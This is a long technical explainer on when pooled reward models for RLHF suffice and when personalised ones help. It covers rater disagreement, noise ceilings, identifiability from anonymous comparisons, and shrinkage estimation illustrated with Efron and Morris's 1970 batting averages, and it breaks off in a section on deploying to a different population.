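# Shared and individual preferences in reward models: when pooled data is enough and when personalisation is needed

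## Reward models and the choice between one for everyone and one for each person

A reward model is a computer model that scores AI outputs, and the scores should predict how much people would prefer each output. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build reward models because almost anybody can say which of two answers is better, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to train the LLM or to select among the LLM's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

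Raters, the people who make the choices, often disagree. Developers usually ignore this and fit a single pooled model to everybody's answers, without recording who gave which. They could instead fit an individual model for each person from that person's answers alone, which would be more relevant to that person but far fewer in number. Researchers on personalisation are largely trying to find out when the pooled model works better than the individual one, and whether a compromise can keep some of the advantages of both.

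### From choices to scores

A rater sees a prompt and two answers, A and B, and picks one. The reward model, written r, takes in the prompt and an answer and returns a number. To connect such numbers with choices, most researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

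The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model's prediction of which of two answers a person will prefer depends only on the difference between their scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one prompt whose answers score 101 and 100 and another whose answers score 1 and 0. For both prompts, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred is 73%. A score therefore does not measure satisfaction on a fixed scale, and is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

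Training usually starts from an existing LLM. Developers add a layer that outputs a single number, then adjust the model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable. The quantity they minimise, the training loss, is simple to state in words: for every comparison, take the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and add up the results. In symbols:

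L(r) = − Σ log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater chose, y⁻ is the answer the rater rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons from all raters. If the two answers score 2 and 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss when the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 when the rater chose the other. "Pooled" means only that the formula does not identify the rater.

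Once trained, the reward model replaces the raters, who cannot read everything an LLM writes. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) describes two common ways of using it. In best-of-N selection, the LLM writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers change the LLM itself so that it writes higher-scoring answers, but penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Neither method collects further human ratings, so the reward model's errors about a user's preferences will carry over to the answers that user receives.

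### What pooling assumes

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 51% of users prefer answer A to a subjective question and 49% prefer answer B. A developer who cannot tell users apart may always give A, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or may mix the answers in proportion to their popularity, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. On average, mixing pleases a user 50.02% of the time, slightly less than the 51% from always giving A. A system that could identify the user could give each person the answer they prefer.

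If pooled data shows that people choose A over B 51% of the time, it does not show whether people disagree with each other or each person wavers. Knowing who is asking helps if 51 people in a hundred firmly want A and 49 firmly want B, but not if each person picks A 51% of the time.

Li and colleagues prove that a pooled model flexible enough to fit its data predicts, for each pair of answers, exactly the share of raters who chose each one. Here it would predict that 51% choose A, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that A's score is only 0.04 higher than B's. This summarises the population accurately, but using the scores to select answers or train an LLM can turn a slim majority into a nearly uniform output. Best-of-N selection takes the higher score however narrow the lead, so everybody gets A. In reinforcement learning, the outcome depends on β. In theory, training multiplies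 the LLM's original probability of writing each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales. If the LLM initially wrote A and B equally often, a β of 0.1 raises the share of A to 60%, and a β of 0.01 raises it to 98%.

Li and colleagues use the term "preference uniformity" for the underlying assumption that, given a prompt, every user has the same probability of preferring response A to response B. They think this is reasonable for matters such as factuality and safety, where people share a standard, but doubtful for style. Barreto and colleagues compare pooled training to imagining a single user whose preferences are the population's average. That user may not resemble any real person. If the raters differ from the people who will use the system, the average also describes the wrong population.

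### Four ways to build the model

A pooled reward model needs less data from each person than a personalised one. A thousand raters who make ten comparisons each supply ten thousand examples, and nobody has to record who made which comparison. But the model loses preferences that differ between people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal answer and another prefers a casual one. Their choices cancel out, so the two answers get about equal scores and the model can't predict which one either user would prefer.

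An individual model uses the same loss, summed over only one person's comparisons. With enough comparisons, it would in theory be the best predictor of that person's preferences (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *When Personalization Meets Reality*). Few people supply that many. PRISM is a dataset of real conversations with LLMs from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the version used in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has an average of six dialogues per person. Rating is also slow. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), participants took nearly 14 minutes to label 50 short scenes from a simple simulated orchard, and comparing pairs of chatbot answers presumably takes longer.

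With so little data, a flexible model overfits, meaning that it memorises the examples and fails on new ones. Models that are only partly individual can also overfit. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tested LoRe, a method that gives each person a few weights on top of components that everyone shares. On Community Alignment, a large dataset of comparisons from five countries, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on and 61% of new ones. The ready-made reward model it started from, which had no training on these people, predicted 64% of the new ones.

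A warm start trains a person's model on other people's answers first, then adjusts it with that person's own. In the simplest version, which Dong and colleagues tested, developers train a pooled model and then continue training it on 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new user. Other versions keep most of the model the same for everyone and fit only a few parameters to each user; Barreto and colleagues call these adaptive reward models. Statisticians working outside AI have long studied how much weight to give one person's few answers relative to the group's many.

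Cai and colleagues go further and train the starting weights. Their method adjusts these weights by one step using a small part of one user's data, checks how well the adjusted weights predict the rest of that user's choices, and then changes the starting weights so that the next such adjustment will work better. On PRISM, this reached 64.8% accuracy for people in the training data. Fitting each person's weights separately, without the learned start, gave 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.3%. These gaps are small, but the order is what one would expect when each person has given only a few answers.

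A warm start can fail because the starting point is bad or because the person has given too few answers to improve on a good one. Barreto and colleagues took a pooled model and refitted only its last layer to ten answers from each new, simulated user. Its predictions did not improve, probably because it had been trained without a record of who gave each answer and so retained too little information about how people differ. When Eldagla and colleagues adjusted a shared model to 60 new users with five comparisons each, accuracy dropped by 1.2 percentage points, and with up to 50 comparisons each it never exceeded the shared model's accuracy.

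Those 60 people may still have wanted different things. In a separate check, Eldagla and colleagues planted strong, opposed preferences in the PRISM data. Their method detected them, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But it may well miss weaker differences, or ones that the underlying reward model represents in some other way.

The remaining option is a model for each group of like-minded people. This requires enough answers from each person to place them in a group, and enough people in each group to train on. Li and colleagues describe each user as a weighted mixture of a few shared profiles, so a user belongs to a single group when one profile has all the weight. Grouping can also help to model new users who have given little feedback. *P-GenRM* (2026) clusters users' preferences, trains the centre of each cluster further, and uses the results as prototypes for these new users.

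Grouping fails when the boundaries are wrong, or when members of one group still differ on what matters, because the model then averages away their differences as a pooled model would. Li and colleagues tried five profiles for ten raters who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The grouped model predicted these raters' choices 59.7% of the time, against 60.3% for a pooled model and 61.7% for one that gave each rater a personal adjustment to a common core. This is weak evidence against grouping, because they had not tuned the number of profiles and ten people are very few to sort into five groups. Dong and colleagues tried a related shortcut, giving each new user the model of the most similar existing user, and it did only marginally better than the pooled model.

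### Known raters and new users

An accuracy figure for a personalised model can measure how well the model predicts further choices by people whose earlier choices it trained on, or how well it predicts the choices of people who were not in the training data. Barreto and colleagues call these intra-user and inter-user generalisation, and many other papers refer to "seen" and "unseen" users. A company with a widely used chatbot cares mostly about new users, because its raters can only be a small fraction of its customers.

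A pooled model should predict new users about as well as the raters it was trained on, as long as the new users resemble those raters, because it doesn't model anyone individually. In the PRISM experiments of Cai and colleagues, the pooled model scored 64.3% on known raters and 64.2% on new users. An individual model can't be built for a new user until that person has answered some questions. More answers from the same raters improve predictions for those raters, but a mathematical bound that Barreto and colleagues derive allows for error in predicting other people that only adding more raters can reduce.

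Papers also define an unseen user differently. For Cai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, an unseen user supplies a few comparisons, which the model uses to adapt before the test. For Li and colleagues, an unseen rater supplies nothing, and the model uses a generic profile learned from everyone. Their best personalised model still scored 60.7% on unseen raters, compared with 59.2% for the pooled model. Keeping track of which rater made each judgement seems to have helped the model learn shared preferences slightly better.

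### Differences between people and differences between situations

One person may want brevity at work and detail when studying. Preferences that vary by situation need a different remedy from preferences that vary by person. A reward model trained with the pooled loss receives the prompt, so it can learn that work emails should be short and explanations for students long, provided that most people agree and the prompt makes the situation clear. It has no input identifying the user, so it cannot learn that one user likes everything short and another likes everything long.

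A personal model can make the opposite mistake. For example, a user may firmly prefer short answers at work and long ones when studying. A model trained only on the user's choices at work may treat brevity as a fixed trait and favour short answers for studying too. If half the training choices come from each setting and the model has only one number for how much the user likes length, the choices cancel out and the user appears to have no preference about length.

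In *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an LLM reads eight of a user's earlier conversations and must work out which preference applies to a new request. In one case, a researcher wants the LLM to stress classical methods in a paper with one collaborator and computational methods in a paper with another. In others, the user's preference has reversed over time. The users are simulated, and the ten LLMs tested date from early 2025 or before, but for every LLM, less than half of what it listed as the user's preferences was right. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether an LLM can hold back a preference where it doesn't belong. The LLM is given a simulated user's stored preferences about tone, style or nicknames and must decide whether to apply them in, say, a message to a tax official about a discrepancy.

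The same confusion can arise in the data before anyone fits a model. If one rater judged mostly work emails and another mostly study questions, their choices may seem to reflect different tastes even if each would have made the same choices in the other's place. Having both raters judge responses to the same prompts would show whether their tastes differ.

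## How disagreement between people is measured

Suppose five raters read two answers, A and B, to each of four prompts and choose as follows:

| Prompt | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Votes for A | Votes for B | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | A | A | A | A | B | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | A | B | B | B | A | 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |
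| 4 | B | B | B | B | A | 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 |

Raw agreement is the share of rater pairs that made the same choice. Five raters form ten pairs, so the four prompts give 40 pairs, of which 26 agree. That is 65%, only 15 percentage points above the 50% expected if the raters chose by tossing coins.

Raw agreement also depends on whether raters may declare a tie. Raters who compared AI-generated research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same verdict in 44% of cases, but opposite verdicts in only 10%. In the rest, one rater had a preference and the other declared a tie.

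### Correcting for chance

In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a measure that subtracts the agreement one would expect by luck. Fleiss' kappa is:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if raters picked labels at random, in the same overall proportions as the real votes. In the table, A received 12 of the 20 votes and B received 8, so Pₑ is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.27. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

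Even when the labels are arbitrary, kappa depends on which answer is called A. If we swap the names of the two answers to prompts 3 and 4, nobody's preferences change and raw agreement is still 65%. But A now has 16 of the 20 votes, so Pₑ rises to 0.68 and kappa falls to −0.09.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement if one LLM wins most comparisons. This can happen when A always stands for one LLM and B for another. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's preference still held in each of 400 situations. Both answered yes every time, so raw agreement was 100% but kappa was undefined (zero divided by zero). Researchers can avoid the problem in pairwise comparisons by assigning the labels A and B at random, which keeps expected agreement near 50% and makes kappa roughly 2 × raw agreement − 1.

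### Who dissents, and how often

Raw agreement and kappa are averages, so they can hide whether disagreement is spread thinly or concentrated in a few comparisons. Dong and colleagues therefore count the share of comparisons on which at least one person dissents and the share on which at least 30% of people depart from the majority. In the table, someone dissents on three of the four prompts (75%). Only one of the four (25%), prompt 3, meets the 30% threshold, because one dissenter in five is only 20%.

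The any-dissent rate rises with the number of raters, even if their tastes are identical. If everybody prefers the same answer but picks the other one by mistake 10% of the time, at least one rater will dissent on 41% of comparisons with five raters and on more than 99% with fifty. The 30% threshold is less sensitive to these mistakes, which push 8% of comparisons over it with five raters and almost none with fifty. But it also leaves out comparisons on which 20% of raters really prefer the other answer.

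Calculating how often each person agrees with the majority vote can show whom a pooled model is likely to serve badly. Ben, Cara and Dev agree with it on all four prompts, Ann on three and Eve on one. Dong and colleagues classify anyone below 50% as a minority user, reasoning that random answers would score 50%. This benchmark is too low for a small group if each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would each agree with the majority 69% of the time, because their own votes help decide it. Leaving out a person's own vote removes this bias.

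Eve's score of 25% could mean that she has unusual tastes. With only four answers, it could also mean that she wasn't paying attention. The surest way to find out is to ask her the same questions again.

### Noise and the room for personalisation

Within-person consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Suppose that Eve has a definite preference in every comparison, but picks the other answer with probability e. Her two answers match if she follows her preference both times or slips both times:

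repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If her answers match 82% of the time, e is 0.1, because 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A model that knew her preferences perfectly would predict 90% of her answers and miss only the slips. No model can be expected to do better. This ceiling is higher than 82% because a slip on either occasion can spoil a match between two of Eve's answers, while only one slip can spoil a match between her answer and a perfect prediction. For any repeat agreement R of at least 50%, the formula rearranges to:

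highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2R − 1)) / 2

In practice some choices are harder than others, which lowers the ceiling. Eve might be certain about 64% of comparisons and answer the other 36% at random. Her answers would still match across the two sessions 82% of the time, since half of the random ones would match by chance, but the best possible model would predict only 82% of them. So a repeat agreement of 82% is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 82% to 90%. If the sessions are close together, Eve may remember what she said, which makes her look more consistent than she is. If they are far apart, she may have changed her mind, and a real change of preference will look like noise.

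The most that personalisation can add is the difference between this ceiling and the pooled model's accuracy for the same person. If a pooled model predicts 70% of Eve's answers and her ceiling is 90%, a personal model could gain at most 20 percentage points. Dong and colleagues, who proposed the measure, could not calculate it for their one dataset of human judgements because the dataset contained no repeated questions. They guessed that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9.

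A simple case shows how disagreement and noise combine. Let a share s of people firmly prefer the more popular answer, let the rest firmly prefer the other, and let everyone slip with probability e. The best pooled model predicts the popular answer for everybody, so its accuracy is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e. A model that knows each person's preference has an accuracy of 1 − e. Subtracting one from the other gives:

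room for personalisation = (1 − s)(1 − 2e)

If tastes split 70–30 and people choose against their own taste 10% of the time, a pooled model predicts 66% of choices correctly. A personal model could reach at most 90%, a gain of 24 points. If people choose against their own taste 30% of the time, the figures are 58% and 70%, and the possible gain falls to 12 points. The split in tastes is the same in both cases, but noisier answers leave less for a personal model to predict.

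A real pooled model may fall short of the best possible pooled model because it had too little data or rates answers poorly. Part of the measured room for improvement then comes from a defect that a better pooled model would fix without information about individuals. The measured room is therefore the most that personalisation could gain, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

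All of this requires knowing who gave which answer. Without that, three very different populations can produce exactly the same data:

| Population | Share choosing A | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Share answering "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans neither way and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
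| Everyone would call it a tie, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous two-way choices, however many, can tell these populations apart. Asking some people the same question twice identifies the population split into halves with firm, opposite preferences, which is the only case where personalisation would help. If people can also decline to choose, researchers can identify the population whose members see the two options as tied.

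Saravanan and colleagues also show how to measure lasting disagreement from repeats. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and imagine averaging each person's answers over many repetitions of the same question. The variance of these averages across people, τ, is the lasting disagreement, and it satisfies:

(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person disagrees with themselves) = τ / 2

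If raters choose at random, they contradict themselves and each other 50% of the time, so τ is 0. If they split into two equal groups with opposite, fixed preferences, they contradict each other 50% of the time but never themselves, so τ is 1. If members of both groups choose against their own preference 10% of the time, they contradict themselves 18% of the time and each other 50% of the time, so τ is 0.64. To use this result, developers can collect ordinary comparisons from most raters and repeat questions only with a smaller group. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, where a rule that used anonymous choices alone did little better than chance at deciding whether to personalise.

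Anonymous choices may not be enough to tell which answer people like more on average, or by how much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that the average reward across users cannot be learned from them. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B for half the population and 5 points lower for the other half. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 37% of choices will favour A. The same 37% would result if everyone scored A about 0.54 points lower than B, although B's average lead in the first population is 2 points.

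An assumption can sometimes replace the missing data. Economics has a similar problem, since inconsistent choices may come from errors or from several different preferences. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) addresses it by assuming that only a few preferences produced the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead assumes that a person's score for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as relevance and style. The weights differ between people, and the paper aims to recover their distribution in the population.

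Disagreement between people can't be measured if each person makes only one two-way choice. Suppose half the population scores answers with one set of weights and the other half uses the exact opposite. Whenever an answer leads by t points for one half, it trails by t points for the other. The two halves choose it with probabilities sigmoid(t) and sigmoid(−t), which add up to 1, so every pair of answers splits the population 50–50. People with no preferences would give the same result, and surveying more people wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

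Offering three answers instead of two can show whether people disagree or are indifferent. Suppose a long answer scores 3 for people who like length and −3 for people who dislike it, a short answer scores the reverse, and a medium answer scores 0 for everyone. If the two groups are the same size, any two of these answers split the vote evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. When people choose among all three, the medium answer gets only about 5% of the votes and the other two get nearly 48% each. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third.

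Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one three-way choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in their features, that the features be unrelated to who sees them, and that extreme weights be rare enough. It also assumes that the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how people choose. Asking repeated questions does not require this assumption.

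With limited data, three-way choices gave a modest gain over two-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and used a method that sorts people into types while training an LLM for each type. Accuracy for each of the opposed personalities was 58% with three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% with two-way choices. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained on plentiful data with the correct personality labels reached 71% to 77%.

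A developer can also infer a person's weights from two-way comparisons if that person answers enough varied ones and the developer records who answered. The number required grows with the number of features, so a detailed model would need many. Even so, patterns that are faint in one answer can become clear over dozens. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained their decisions. Agreement between any two of them was moderate, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single judgement and explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50. Much of this accuracy came from how the annotators wrote, so the result doesn't show that preferences between AI answers are equally stable.

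### Shared taste, private taste and noise

Reliable average ratings don't show that individual judges agree. Many psychologists who study beauty once believed that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, because a second group of judges would produce nearly the same average ratings. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objected that averages become reliable whenever there are enough judges. If 80 judges' ratings correlate at only 0.10 with each other, the usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, is still 0.90. Low correlations between judges don't prove that tastes differ either, since judges may be inconsistent in their own ratings.

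Hönekopp asked 31 people to rate 77 faces for attractiveness from 1 to 7, twice, a week apart. This made it possible to divide the variance in the ratings by source. Shared taste, meaning some faces got higher ratings from people in general, accounted for 34%. Private taste, meaning particular judges repeatedly rated particular faces higher or lower than other judges did, accounted for 33%. Noise made up 18%. Most of the rest came from some judges giving higher ratings overall, which may reflect real enthusiasm or a generous use of the scale. Pairwise comparisons avoid this ambiguity, because a harsh judge and a generous one can still choose the same face.

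With noise and generosity excluded, private taste made up 49% of taste in the experiment with 77 faces, 56% in one with faces and judges from three racial groups, and 44% in one with 100 students. In all three, judges' ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with their own ratings a week later, but only at 0.31 to 0.43 with other people's. Dividing the correlation with others by the correlation with oneself gives a quick estimate of the shared part of taste. For the 77 faces, this is 0.40 / 0.74, or 54%, close to the 51% from the full calculation.

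Later studies found a similar balance for faces but not for everything else. A project led by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer, in which more than 35,000 people rated faces online, put agreement about beauty at roughly 50%, according to Medical News Today. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated both faces and abstract paintings, and private taste made up 40% of taste in faces and 75% in paintings. Agreement also depends on the kind of judgement people make. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of how male or female a face looked correlated at 0.87 with the same person's later ratings and 0.79 with other people's, so nearly all of the stable part was shared. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

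These percentages also depend on what people have to choose from. When Hönekopp repeated the analysis using only faces of middling attractiveness, the share due to private taste rose to 84%. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The amount of private taste had barely changed, but the faces in the second set differed much more in ways that everyone noticed. The same should happen with AI answers. Raters will mostly agree if each pair contains a good answer and a broken one, and will disagree more if both are competent. If people's tastes differ about some quality but both answers are alike in that quality, their choices can't reveal the difference in taste.

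The response format also affects how much disagreement is measured. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found more shared variance when people answered yes or no than when they used a graded scale. Reward models mostly learn from forced choices, which may also make people look more alike than graded ratings would.

### Consistency in judgements of AI answers

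In 2022, OpenAI reported that the labellers who supplied the training data for InstructGPT, an RLHF-trained forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement within a separate group of labellers was about 77%. The 73% figure could mean that all the labellers had the same preferences but chose the wrong response by mistake 16% of the time. It could equally mean that they made no mistakes and that, on each comparison, 16% of them really preferred the other response. Personalisation would help only in the second case.

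In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them returned three days later to judge some of the same pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). When they had originally called one answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

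If these had been simple two-way choices, 68% repeat agreement would imply that no model could predict more than 80% of the answers. The limit would be about 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. The real limits are uncertain because there were only ten participants, and because they could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been from a preference to a tie. Still, 68% is well below the 82% in the earlier example. If it is typical, much of the disagreement between raters could be noise, and a personal model that predicts 75% of a user's choices correctly may have little room to improve.

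People may be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact rating on a scale with several points is harder than choosing the same answer twice, so these figures suggest fairly steady judgement. But the ratings were of similarity, and a person can see how two answers differ without having a settled view of which is better.

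Repeating a comparison also tests only whether people make the same choice again. What they say they like can be a poor guide to that choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each participant built and edited a profile of their preferences and circumstances with help from ChatGPT, then compared an answer that drew on the profile with one that didn't. Under an instruction to use the profile where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other 42% of the time. An LLM judge with access to the profiles chose the personalised answers substantially more often. The profiles may have been accurate but irrelevant to many of the questions. Even so, someone who trained a reward model on the profiles would have overestimated how much people wanted personalised answers.

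Immediate choices have a similar weakness when people can only judge an answer properly after using it. A user may prefer a confident medical explanation on first reading and think much less of it after talking to a doctor. Asking again three days later won't reveal the problem if the user has learned nothing in between. Consistent choices are predictable, but the person may still come to regret them.

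## Baseball averages: when the group improves an estimate of one person

Statisticians have a rule for combining one person's noisy data with data from a group, and its best-known demonstration uses baseball. A player's batting average is hits divided by official turns at bat (at-bats), so 18 hits in 45 at-bats gives .400. Early in a season, luck strongly affects this figure, much as slips affect a new user's first few comparisons.

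Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 players who had each batted 45 times in the first weeks of the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They moved every average about 79% of the way towards the group mean of .265, instead of making the obvious prediction that each player would keep his early average. The highest, Roberto Clemente's .400, became .290, and the lowest, .156, became .239.

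These predictions reduced the total squared error, the sum of the squared differences between prediction and outcome, from 17.56 to 5.01 on a transformed scale that makes the noise about equal for every player. On the ordinary scale, the total fell from 0.077 to 0.022, according to Albert (2024) in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium*, who takes the numbers from Efron and Morris's popular 1977 article. On both scales, the error fell by about 71%.

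The adjusted prediction was closer for 15 of the 18 players in the 1975 paper. Perreault (2018), in *Stein's paradox and batting averages*, counts 16 by including Clemente. Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, so his early average missed by .054. The adjusted figure missed by .056 on the transformed scale and by .052 on the ordinary one. The adjusted prediction was worse on both scales for Swoboda and Rodriguez, whose early averages happened to be almost right.

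A fully pooled prediction would have given every player .265. Its total squared error, calculated from the season's results in Efron's *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* (2010), is 0.024, nearly as good as the 0.022 from the adjusted averages. So most of the gain came from the group average. But the pooled prediction would have missed Clemente by .081, considerably more than his own average or his adjusted average did.

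### How much weight a person's own answers deserve

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, or partial pooling. Let m be the group mean and x the average of one person's n answers. The estimate for that person is:

estimate = m + w(x − m)

A weight w of 0 gives the pooled estimate and a weight of 1 gives the individual one. The best weight depends on how much people really differ and how noisy their answers are. Call the variance of true values between people t² and the noise variance of a single answer s². Averaging n answers reduces the noise variance to s²/n. For a person whose true value lies at distance d from the group mean, the expected squared error is:

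w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × d²

The first term comes from the noise in the person's own answers, and the second from pulling the person towards a mean that isn't theirs. Across the whole group, d² averages t². The weight that makes the average error smallest is then:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

Suppose t² is 1 and s² is 9, so a single answer contains far more noise than information about the person. The table gives the average squared error of each kind of estimate. It also gives the share of people in a normally distributed population for whom shrinkage is less accurate than using their own data alone.

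| Answers per person | Weight on own data | Error, individual | Error, pooled | Error, partly pooled | Worse off than with own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8% |
| 81 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 | 15% |

Partial pooling barely improves on the pooled estimate when there is one answer, or on the individual estimate when there are 81. It helps most in between, around n = s²/t², where the two estimates are equally reliable and each gets half the weight. For the batters, a weight of 0.21 implies a standard deviation of about .034 for true ability and about .066 for luck over 45 at-bats. A player would need nearly 170 at-bats for his own average to get half the weight.

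The fewer answers a person has given, the less weight those answers should get relative to the group average. Efron and Morris show this with test results for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its age distribution predicted, but it had so few samples that the standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage cut its figure to 3.5%. The next city's figure, with a standard error of 4 points, fell only from 21% to 19%, which put it well ahead of the first. Without the same correction, a ranking of chatbot users by how strongly they appear to favour short responses would tend to have the users with the least data at both ends.

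To use the weight formula, a developer has to estimate both t² and s². The spread of people's observed averages reflects real differences plus noise, so subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of t². If the averages vary no more than they would from noise alone, the estimated weight falls to about zero and everybody gets the group mean.

### Who is harmed

Shrinkage lowers the average error, but not everyone's. A person relying on their own data alone has an expected squared error of s²/n. Setting the error formula above this figure and substituting the best weight shows that shrinkage harms a person when:

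d² > 2t² + s²/n

At nine answers in the example, the right-hand side is 3, so pooling gives worse estimates for people more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, about 8% of a normal population. As answers accumulate, pooling worsens the estimates for a larger share of people, but by a smaller amount. For someone three standard deviations out, the expected squared error at nine answers is 2.5 with pooling and 1 without it. At 81 answers, it is 0.18 with pooling and 0.11 without it.

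People closest to the mean lose some accuracy too, compared with using the group mean alone. With nine answers each, this affects anyone within 0.58 standard deviations of the mean, about 44% of the population, because their own answers add more noise than information. A developer can't simply give these people the group mean, because nine noisy answers aren't enough to identify them reliably.

Efron and Morris included Clemente because they expected an extreme player to be a hard case for their method. By the estimates above, shrinkage should make the estimate worse for batters more than about .082 from the mean. Clemente's later average was .081 from it, so a near tie is about what the formula predicts for him. A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows the harm more clearly. Nine of its ten true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4. Shrinkage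 towards zero reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of the other nine values, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

One remedy is to limit how far the group average can move any player's estimate. If no estimate may move more than one standard deviation of noise from the player's own average, Clemente's becomes .334, close to the .346 he achieved. This loses only about 10% of the overall advantage. Efron and Morris calculate that a tighter limit reduces the worst expected error for any one player from 4.6 times that of the player's own average to 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the advantage.

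Such a limit protects people who really are unusual, but it makes predictions worse for people who only look unusual. Thurman Munson started the season at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. His prediction had the largest error under every method that Efron and Morris tried, and both of the limits they tested increased that error by keeping the prediction closer to his unlucky start. Efron and Morris could single out Clemente as an exceptional hitter because they knew his record from earlier seasons, which was not in the data.

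The 8% figure also depends on people's true values following a normal distribution. If most people are near the average and a few have strong, unusual tastes, the standard weight pulls the estimates for those few much too far toward the average. Efron (2023) illustrates this in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator* with measurements of 6,033 genes, most of them unrelated to prostate cancer. The standard formula shrank a measured effect of 4 to 0.90, while a method that learned the shape of the distribution from the data shrank it only to 2.56. But learning that shape takes thousands of cases, and Efron sees little hope of doing it with twenty or fewer.

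### When the group is the wrong one

So far the group mean has been the mean of the population the person belongs to. Suppose instead that a developer collects data in one country and deploys the model in another, where the true mean differs by b. If the developer keeps the same weight, the average squared error in the new population is:

w² × s²/n + (1 − w)² × (t² + b²)

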